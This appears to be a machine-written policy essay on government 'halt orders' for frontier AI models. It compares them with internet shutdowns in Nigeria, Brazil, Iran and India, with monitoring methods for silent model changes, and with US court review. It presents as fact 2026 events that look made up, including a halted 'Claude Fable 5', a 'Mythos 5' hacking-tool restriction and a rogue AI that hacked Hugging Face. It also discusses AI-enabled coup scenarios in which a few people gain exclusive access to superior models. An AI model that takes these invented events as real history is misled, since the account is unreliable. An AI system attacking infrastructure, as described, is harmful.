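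Anthropic's prospectus treats government pressure as a serious risk. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, reports that it mentions investigations, selective application of rules, worse treatment in government contracts, and visa decisions for its staff. Companies have a legal incentive to disclose too many risks to investors rather than too few, but the list still shows how many ways a hostile administration can already hurt an AI developer. A halt power would work faster. An investigation takes months and a visa refusal affects one employee, but Anthropic's newest models became unavailable within hours of a letter.

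### What Nigeria and Brazil got by blocking a platform

Governments have used network powers to make technology companies negotiate. On 2 June 2021 Twitter deleted a post by Nigeria's president, Muhammadu Buhari, that invoked the country's civil war and threatened people he accused of misbehaving. Two days later the government announced it was suspending Twitter, saying that people were persistently using it to undermine Nigeria's existence. Mobile operators blocked the site on the telecoms regulator's instructions.

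The block lasted just over seven months, until 13 January 2022. The government said Twitter had agreed to set up a legal entity in Nigeria, appoint a country representative, pay local taxes, and give officials access to the portals it uses to handle requests from governments and police. It said Twitter had also agreed to respect Nigerian law, culture and history. Most of these terms had little to do with the stated emergency. Paying local taxes, for example, does not prevent incitement to violence. But a local representative gives the authorities someone to summon, so they may not need another block the next time they want a post removed or left up.

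Brazil's block of X in 2024 was closer to ordinary law enforcement. Supreme Court justice Alexandre de Moraes had ordered X to suspend accounts that he said were spreading disinformation and attacking democratic institutions. X refused, closed its Brazilian office, and then missed a deadline to name a legal representative. Moraes ordered the block on 30 August, and a panel of five justices upheld it. X came back on 8 October after it suspended the accounts, appointed a representative and paid about $5 million in fines.

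These terms matched the orders X had disobeyed, so Brazil did not use the block to get something unrelated, though critics of Moraes called the orders themselves censorship. His method of collecting the fines is harder to defend, because he froze the Brazilian bank accounts of Starlink, a satellite internet company that Elon Musk also controlled but that had a different set of shareholders. An official might similarly pressure an AI developer through its investors or the cloud companies that rent it servers.

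Governments can pressure telecom companies even without imposing a block, because the companies need a licence to operate. Vodafone said in January 2011 that local law required it to obey the Egyptian shutdown order. A few days later, it said the authorities were using emergency powers to make mobile operators send government messages to their customers.

Nigeria's regulator fined the mobile operator MTN $5.2 billion in 2015 for failing to disconnect 5.1 million unregistered SIM cards in time. The following year MTN settled for 330 billion naira, then about $1.7 billion, and agreed to list its shares on the Nigerian stock exchange. The fine had a safety purpose, since criminals used unregistered phones, but the listing did not make anyone safer.

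### What is different about an AI company

A developer in the United States has more to lose from its own government than Twitter had in Nigeria. Twitter could do without one modest market for seven months. Anthropic lost its new models worldwide in a single evening, and it couldn't easily have moved its staff, chips and investors to another country. But a US company can sue in independent courts and attract support from other large companies that fear the same treatment.

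Unlike telecom companies, AI developers also don't need a licence to operate. President Trump's executive order of 2 June ruled out mandatory licensing for frontier models, but the R Street Institute thought the letter ten days later imposed a licence requirement anyway, with less procedure. A permanent licensing system might be clearer and more predictable than such letters. But if companies had to renew their licences every year, officials could make requests at each renewal, much as telecom regulators do.

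The biggest difference from an internet shutdown is that the government uses the product. The military relied on Claude in the Iran war even after the contract talks collapsed. Adevărul, citing Al Jazeera, reports that the military had also used Claude in the January operation that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. A government that needs a model will hesitate to halt it, which gives the developer some bargaining power.

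That protection may not last. By mid-June the Pentagon had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models, and it promised not to depend on one provider again. Using several providers is sensible purchasing, but the Pentagon could then halt or exclude any one developer with less disruption to its own work. Reliance also gives officials a motive to pressure developers, because they care much more about the rules inside a model they want to use. Nigeria's government wanted to control what people posted on Twitter, but it didn't need Twitter to plan its military operations.

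Officials can also write a halt order that exempts the government, much as Commerce exempted a list of approved organisations from the Mythos 5 restriction in June. If officials can keep using a model while denying it to the public, their own reliance on it no longer protects anyone else from a halt.

### Could halt orders give a few people exclusive access?

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a paper by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, describes where this might lead. People who seize power have always needed help from many others, including soldiers and officials, some of whom may refuse. The paper argues that very capable AI could do much of these helpers' work. One of the main risks it describes is that a few people, perhaps a head of state and his allies or the leaders of an AI company, could gain exclusive access to systems far better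 than anyone else's at designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking.

Officials who plotted to use selective halt orders to their own advantage would need to keep access to a model after halting it for the public. No other group could have a model nearly as good, and the advantage would have to last long enough to use.

The list of approved Mythos 5 users shows that the first condition is realistic. For four days, no outside organisation could use one of the world's best hacking tools without the Commerce Secretary's permission. Nothing suggests he misused the list, and the approved organisations were supposed to be defending their systems. But a later official could drop a critic's newspaper or an opposition-run state from a similar list while keeping the security services on it.

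The main obstacle to using a halt to favor one company is that other developers' models might be almost as good, so an official would have to halt those too. Even then, each halted company would keep its weights and could use them internally, unless the order also covered research. The AI Kill Switch Act is about systems on sale, so it would be poorly suited to this purpose. The FRONTIER Act would suit it better because it would let the Commerce Secretary suspend development itself. An official who suspended four companies and left a friendly fifth running could give that company a growing lead.

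How much a lead matters depends on how fast AI is progressing. With today's systems, closed models' lead of about four months over open-weight ones would hardly let a government overpower its own population. But Forethought's scenario assumes that AI will speed up AI research, so that a lead of a few months could matter as much as a lead of several years does now. If that happens, a halt that looked like a temporary safety measure could do lasting political damage.

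Selective halt orders are an awkward way to carry out a coup, though. A president who wanted exclusive access could more simply ask one company for a private, unannounced version of its next model, without interrupting anyone's service. The more realistic danger is that he would threaten the company with a halt order to make it agree.

### If the government doesn't hold the switch

Without a public halt power, the companies alone decide which models run and who gets them. Anthropic itself had chosen the first users of Mythos 5 before any official wrote a list. Companies can also cut off customers for commercial reasons. In June 2025, when OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf, a maker of coding tools, Anthropic sharply reduced Windsurf's access to Claude. Anthropic had no obligation to supply a competitor, but Windsurf's users had no say in the decision.

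The Pentagon raised a version of the same objection when its officials feared that a private company could make a model refuse in a crisis, under rules that no voter had approved. Many people who are glad that Anthropic refused to support mass surveillance might feel differently about a company that refused to help a government they liked. Forethought's worry about company leaders also supports giving the government some power, since a halt order might be the only quick way to stop executives from using a dangerous system for themselves.

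Commentators in TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful* disagreed about who should hold that power. Ranjith Raghunath of CX Data Labs thought companies were still best placed to regulate AI, since he believed the government was using regulation "as a cudgel" against Anthropic. Mike Litvinenko, who runs Eximion, preferred a public body with technical expertise, a clear standard of evidence and court oversight, because developers profit from shipping new capabilities quickly. Rafael Sarim Oezdemir trusted neither companies nor governments and wanted an independent international authority. That would avoid domestic favouritism, but no such body exists, and the US and Chinese governments are unlikely to hand one their best models soon.

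*An AI 'Kill Switch'*, by the campaign group ControlAI, proposes that companies and governments both have switches, and that all advanced AI services be shut down for five minutes every six months as practice. Having two switches would help when a company is unwilling to act, but it wouldn't protect a company from an unfair order, because either holder could turn the model off even if the other objected.

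Days before the June letter, Dario Amodei wrote that the government should be able "to block or deter deployment" of a frontier model if a third-party assessment found unacceptable risks. He also asked for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". On the night Anthropic withdrew Fable, it repeated that it wanted the government to have the power to block unsafe models, under a fair and transparent process set out in law.

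Amodei has an interest in outside assessment, since it may burden smaller rivals and suits a company that already spends heavily on safety. The proposal is still a good one, because an assessor who tested every comparable model in the same way would have found in June that others shared Fable's weakness. An official who halted only Fable would then have had to explain why. The assessor would need some independence, or officials could pressure him in the same way.

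The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* notes that Lieu and Moran's bill would give the decision to the same administration that had spent the year fighting Anthropic. Congress could borrow a remedy from that fight. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a defence bill, under discussion in July, that would have prohibited the Pentagon from designating an American company a supply chain risk for declining contract terms. A halt law could likewise forbid officials to consider a company's contracts or politics, and let them require only steps that reduce the danger before lifting an order. An official could still threaten a company over the phone, but its lawyers could reply that the law didn't let him carry out the threat. That would lower *p* in the calculation and make refusing less risky.

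## Who would notice an abusive order, and who could overturn it?

Outsiders can usually tell within hours that a country has gone offline, though they can rarely tell why from the data alone. They would notice the withdrawal of a popular AI model at least as quickly, but they could easily miss a slowed model, a suspended account or a threat that a company gave in to. Even if the company went to court, an order as short as the one in June 2026 would probably end before any judge ruled on it.

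### How outsiders detect an internet shutdown

A shutdown can leave three main traces. Traffic from the country falls, the published routes to its networks may disappear, and its computers stop answering test messages. Cloudflare's Radar service flags large departures from expected traffic. NetBlocks, an independent monitoring organisation, posted connectivity updates at least once a day during Iran's January 2026 shutdown, according to *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (2026).

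The Internet Outage Detection and Analysis project (IODA), based at Georgia Tech, combines several signals. *Destination Unreachable* (Bischof, Pitcher and colleagues, 2023) describes three of them and how far each must fall to set off an automatic alert.

| Signal | What IODA counts | Alert when the count falls below |
|---|---|---|
| Routes | Blocks of 256 addresses that other networks can find a route to | 99% of the median for the past 24 hours |
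| Probes | Blocks that answer test messages | 80% of the median for the past seven days |
| Stray traffic | Addresses that send data to an unused part of the internet | 25% of the median for the past seven days |

The thresholds differ because routes are normally steady and stray traffic varies a lot. Any one signal can give a false alarm, but two rarely do at once, so the researchers look for a drop in at least two signals, or in one signal with confirmation from another source, before recording an outage.

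Between January 2018 and August 2021, only 45 of the 82 nationwide full shutdowns in Access Now's data matched an event in IODA's, and 30 of the 182 shutdowns on IODA's list matched nothing in Access Now's. Both lists were compiled partly by hand, so a missing entry doesn't prove that the instruments missed a shutdown, but anyone relying on one list would miss some shutdowns. IODA is also weak at detecting shutdowns of mobile networks, where many phones share one public address. That is a serious gap in India, which had 85% of the full shutdowns below national level in Access Now's data. Of those, 72% affected only mobile networks.

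Governments can make a shutdown harder to measure. When Iran cut access in 2019, the share of its address blocks with a published route fell from 85% to as low as 55%. *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, 2026) found that in the 2022 and 2026 shutdowns, 80% to 88% of the blocks kept their routes while the state's international gateway silently discarded the traffic, so someone watching only the routes would have seen almost nothing. Scans of the internet misled in the opposite direction. After access returned, the scans counted 3.6 times as many Iranian machines as before the shutdowns, mostly because equipment at the gateway was replying for machines that didn't exist. Nobody could have missed a blackout of nearly three months, but an outsider with one source of data could have badly misjudged it.

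The cause of an outage is harder to establish than the outage itself. A power cut in Tanzania in June 2026 left nearly the same pattern in Cloudflare's data as the government's election blackout the previous October (Ohlsen, *Natural disasters and government interference*, 2026). HSToday's *Cloudflare Reports Fewer Global Government Internet Shutdowns, Ongoing Disruptions in Late 2025* (2026) reports that Cloudflare recorded only one government-directed shutdown in the last quarter of 2025. But *How Governments Turn the Internet into a Weapon* (Schneier and Rosson, 2025) lists four large ones from roughly the same months.

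The timing of an outage can help show whether it was deliberate. *First Interdisciplinary, Longitudinal Study of Internet Shutdowns and Outages* (Bischof, Pitcher and colleagues) compared 219 nationwide shutdowns with 714 accidental outages and found that shutdowns were more likely to start exactly on the hour. They were also 16 times more likely to coincide with elections and nine times more likely to coincide with protests. Accidental outages showed no such pattern.

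Only 23% of the 933 events were shutdowns, so an unexplained national outage on an ordinary day is probably an accident. During an election, the odds that an outage is deliberate rise about sixteenfold, from 219:714 to roughly 5:1, or a probability of about 83%. This is a rough estimate, and it may not hold for other countries because most of the recorded shutdowns took place in Myanmar, Syria and Iraq.

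Blocks on single websites are even harder to confirm. The Open Observatory of Network Interference (OONI) relies on volunteers who test websites from inside a country. *ICLab* (2019), a paper about a competing system, examined 12,506 suspicious responses that OONI's volunteers had reported in two months of 2018 and classified only 3,201 as censorship, which would make about three-quarters of them false alarms. OONI may well have improved since, but a monitor of AI services would face a similar problem, because much of what looks like interference has an innocent cause.

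### What an AI halt would leave behind

Everyone who tried to use Claude Fable 5 on the night of 12 June could see that it was unavailable. They learned the reason from Anthropic, which, as Frazier points out, disclosed the order while the government did not. If Anthropic had blamed a technical fault, outsiders would have known when access ended but not that an official had ended it.

Smaller measures would be easier to overlook. A throttled model looks like a busy one, and a disabled capability may look like a bug or an ordinary refusal. A researcher's test account keeps working when the company suspends someone else's, so testing wouldn't reveal the suspension. If a company gives in to a threat before changing anything, researchers have no change to measure.

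Even widespread faults can go undetected. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that infrastructure bugs degraded Claude's answers for weeks in 2025 before anyone identified them, although they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at the peak.

Researchers have started to build monitors that would catch such changes. A language model chooses each token, a word or part of a word, from a list of probabilities, and some APIs return part of that list. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" every hour and checked whether the average probabilities had shifted. In tests on deliberately altered models, the method gave a changed model a higher change score than an unchanged one about 91.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

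The researchers then monitored 189 endpoints, each being one model as served by one provider, for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. When they asked four of the providers about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details, so the researchers couldn't confirm how many of the changes they suspected were real.

This method works only if the API returns probabilities, which 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach on OpenRouter did. The method in the 2026 study by Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues needs only the model's text output. It looks for prompts where two tokens are almost equally likely to come next, because a tiny change to the model will then tip it towards one of them. It scored 0.9 on the same scale, and hourly checks would cost about 50 cents a year for each endpoint. Over 23 days, eight of 53 endpoints appeared to change.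 One provider confirmed in its public log that it had replaced one model with an entirely different one.

A government might instead want a company to use a weaker model only for some requests, such as those about computer security. *API-TAIL* (2026), a preprint from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tests for this kind of partial substitution with 200 requests. On 26 endpoints that served the model they claimed to, its false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. When a tenth of the answers came from the main substitute, it detected the substitution in 33% to 100% of trials, depending on the model and how the researchers sent the requests. In one setting, where the substitute was an older model from the same family, it caught none. An adapted version of the method in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) also caught none in the settings where the researchers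 compared the two. *API-TAIL* also requires the weights of the model the provider claims to be running, so no outsider could use it on Claude or GPT.

A company could help by supplying evidence of how it computed each answer, a technique called verifiable computation. *IMMACULATE* (2026) uses this technique to check individual requests. Each check catches a substituted model more than 40% of the time, and quantization, which means storing the weights less precisely to save money, at least 1.3% of the time. If checks are independent, 200 of them would catch quantization at least once with a probability of about 93% (1 − 0.987²⁰⁰). The paper puts the false-alarm rate below one in 100,000 requests, or at most 0.2% over 200 checks, but it extrapolates that rate from only a few thousand requests.

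None of these methods can show that an official asked for the change. In the 2025 study, endpoints changed an average of 0.86 times a year, so someone watching 100 endpoints would expect about 86 changes a year, perhaps none of them ordered by a government. A change that follows a known dispute is better evidence, because at that rate a given endpoint has only about a 4% chance of changing for routine reasons in a particular 18-day period.

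The leading models are also the least monitored. The 2025 study included no endpoints run by Anthropic or Google, and the 2026 study excluded expensive endpoints.

The AI Kill Switch Act's duty to notify users would make an order harder to keep secret. The U.S. House text covers "each operator or user" of the model, which, read literally, includes everyone even if the order suspends only 20 accounts. But the duty applies only to emergency orders under that law. An official who wanted to avoid publicity could still use a phone call or a confidential export-control letter.

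### India's attempt to regulate shutdowns

The Indian government often shuts down networks, so India is a test of whether publicity and review can restrain such a government. On 4 August 2019, the authorities cut phone and internet service in Jammu and Kashmir, just before the government ended the region's special constitutional status. Anuradha Bhasin, executive editor of the *Kashmir Times*, petitioned the Supreme Court because her journalists could not work.

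The court ruled on 10 January 2020, in *Anuradha Bhasin v. Union of India*, that the constitution protects speech and trade carried on over the internet. It set three main conditions for shutdown orders:

- the government must publish them, so that the people affected can challenge them;
- they must be proportionate, which includes considering less restrictive measures;
- they must be temporary, and a review committee must re-examine them within seven working days of each previous review.

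The government had not given the court all of its orders, which strengthened the case for requiring their publication. The judges told officials to review the orders but did not restore the internet themselves. High-speed mobile service did not return to the whole region until February 2021, 13 months after the ruling.

Many officials ignored the conditions. Human Rights Watch and the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital-rights group, reported in *"No Internet Means No Work, No Pay, No Food"* (2023) that 18 of India's 28 states had shut down the internet at least once in the three years after the judgment. Eleven of the 18 had not published their orders. In 2021 a parliamentary committee found that neither of the two ministries responsible kept records of shutdowns. Since late 2020 Indian rules have limited each order to 15 days, but officials can issue another when it runs out.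 The review committees consist of senior civil servants, so the government reviews its own orders.

The ruling may have contributed to the fall in India's shutdowns by 2025, but the effect would have been slow, and a calmer year could also explain the fall. It is clearer that a duty to publish does little unless someone enforces it, for example by making unpublished orders invalid.

### An 18-day order under the AI Kill Switch Act

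The table applies the bill's deadlines to an order given at the same time as the June 2026 order and lasting the same 18 days.

| Time after the order | Date | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Friday 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | The company receives the order |
| 48 hours | Sunday 14 June, 5:21 p.m. | Last chance to ask the Secretary of Homeland Security to reconsider |
| 7 days | Friday 19 June | Last day for the Secretary to answer; silence counts as refusal |
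| 18 days | Tuesday 30 June | The order ends |
| 60 days | Tuesday 11 August | Last day to petition the federal appeals court in Washington |

The order would end 42 days before the deadline for challenging it in court. A company could file much sooner, because the text doesn't require it to ask the Secretary for reconsideration first. Asking may delay the case, since federal courts generally won't hear a company's challenge while its request for reconsideration is pending. A company that asked at the last moment and got no reply might not get into court until day seven, with 11 days of the order left.

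A final judgment in 11 days would be unusually fast. The same appeals court upheld the Pentagon's supply chain designation 190 days after Anthropic received it. In the company's other case, Judge Lin issued a temporary block 27 days after the government announced its measures. At either speed, the 18-day order would have ended before the court ruled.

The company's best hope would be to ask the appeals court to suspend the order while the case continued. Under the bill, petitioning the Secretary doesn't automatically suspend an order, but the court keeps its usual power to suspend one. The company would have to show, among other things, that it was likely to win, and judges might be reluctant to overrule a security official before they had seen the technical evidence.

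Once the order ended, the government could ask the court to dismiss the case as moot, meaning there was nothing left to decide. American courts make an exception for short-lived orders, but only if the company shows a reasonable expectation of facing another one. The bill provides no compensation for a wrongful order, so a company that won might get little more than a statement that it had been right. That may not be worth the legal fees and bad feeling, even though it would be useful to the next company that received an order.

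There is a good safety reason for keeping a halt order in force during an appeal. A company that has preserved its weights can restart a model later, but harm such as ten deaths is irreversible. The attack on Hugging Face peaked over three days. If a request for reconsideration had automatically suspended a halt order, a system like the one involved could have kept running for up to a week.

The strength of this reason depends on the danger. In the earlier example, halting one model cost the company about $19 million a day, or $135 million over a week. If leaving a dangerous model on for that week would cause $1 billion in damage, keeping the order in force is worthwhile if officials are right more than 12% of the time (135 ÷ 1,135). If the damage would be only $100 million, the bill's minimum for economic harm, they have to be right more than 57% of the time (135 ÷ 235). Neither figure includes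 customers' losses or the political harm of an abusive order. So an order should automatically stay in force during an appeal when the danger is grave, but the case for this is much weaker for incidents that caused no damage, which the bill also covers.

### Who could bring a case

The bill lets only the company under the order petition the appeals court. AI developers have excellent lawyers and plenty of money, and a halt causes them a large, obvious loss to complain about. But they also have reasons to settle. In June Anthropic negotiated with the Commerce Department while one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued. Anthropic did go to court against the Pentagon, but settling that dispute would probably have meant giving up restrictions it cared about. A company that can get its model back in two weeks by making acceptable promises may not want a judgment, even if everyone else would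 benefit from one.

Customers would find it harder to sue. A US court will hear a case only if the person bringing it has standing, meaning an injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. A business that lost access to a model because of a publicly disclosed order has a plausible injury. But the government could argue that Congress, by naming only the company, meant to bar challenges from everyone else. The Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *Block v. Community Nutrition Institute* (1984), holding that consumers could not challenge federal orders on milk prices because the law had left such challenges to the dairy industry. Customers might still bring a constitutional claim, perhaps based on their right to receive information.

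Informal pressure would be even harder to challenge. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), social media users claimed that officials had pushed platforms into removing their posts. The Supreme Court held that they lacked standing, partly because the platforms had their own reasons for moderating such posts. A customer who lost an AI account after an official privately phoned the company would have the same trouble proving who was responsible.

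Internet shutdowns have far more victims, but each may have lost too little to justify the cost of a lawsuit, and the shutdown itself makes it difficult to find a lawyer or gather evidence. Many victims also live in countries where judges rarely rule against the government. Some have still won. In January 2019, Zimbabwe's High Court took less than a week to rule that the minister behind a shutdown had no authority to order it, and access returned. West Africa's regional court declared Nigeria's Twitter ban unlawful in July 2022, but the ban had ended six months earlier.

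Journalists and civil-society groups, not telecom companies, brought these cases and the Indian one. That is a reason to let affected customers and public-interest groups challenge AI halt orders too, since the company with the best lawyers may be the first to make a deal with the government.

### Which protections carry over

A requirement to give written reasons for internet shutdowns could easily be applied to orders halting frontier AI. The AI Kill Switch Act provides for giving such reasons to Congress but doesn't expressly require the Secretary to give them to the company. Lutnick's June letter gave no explanation, so Anthropic had to guess what would satisfy him. Reasons written at the time of an order also make it harder for an official to invent better ones later.

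A government can normally publish an internet shutdown order in full, because knowing about it doesn't help anyone start a riot, but an order to halt an AI model might describe a jailbreak that still works on other companies' models. The government could publish the company, the model, the legal basis and the expected end date at once, and withhold the technical details until developers have fixed the problem. Security researchers already handle newly discovered software flaws in much the same way. A judge could read the withheld details in private, so that protecting them would not require keeping the whole order secret. The letter Bloomberg published in June did not explain how to perform the jailbreak, so officials had little safety reason to keep it confidential.

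Expiry dates carry over too, but India's experience suggests that a limit on each order isn't enough if officials can renew it themselves. The emergency restraining orders used in American courts are a better model. A judge can issue one without hearing the other side, but it lapses within 14 days unless the judge extends it or the other side agrees to extend it. If halt orders worked like this, officials could act at once and would then have to persuade a judge to let the order continue. The 18-day restrictions in June would have needed a judge's approval for the last four days. Officials should find it easy to justify extending an order against an agent that was still loose.

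Independent review would require people who understand AI models, which judges usually don't. A court could appoint its own expert to repeat the test that led to the order and run it on competing models. The expert would need to use the halted model, so the company would have to keep it running in a closed environment after customers lost access. India's committees show the risk of leaving review to colleagues of the official who gave the order. The US bill comes close to this by having the Secretary reconsider his own decision.

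Network law offers less help with requests that never become orders. Congress could require officials to record every request that a company restrict a model, and require the company to send its own record to a court or an independent inspector. An official and a frightened company might both leave out a threatening call, but each would risk being exposed by the other's record or by a former employee.
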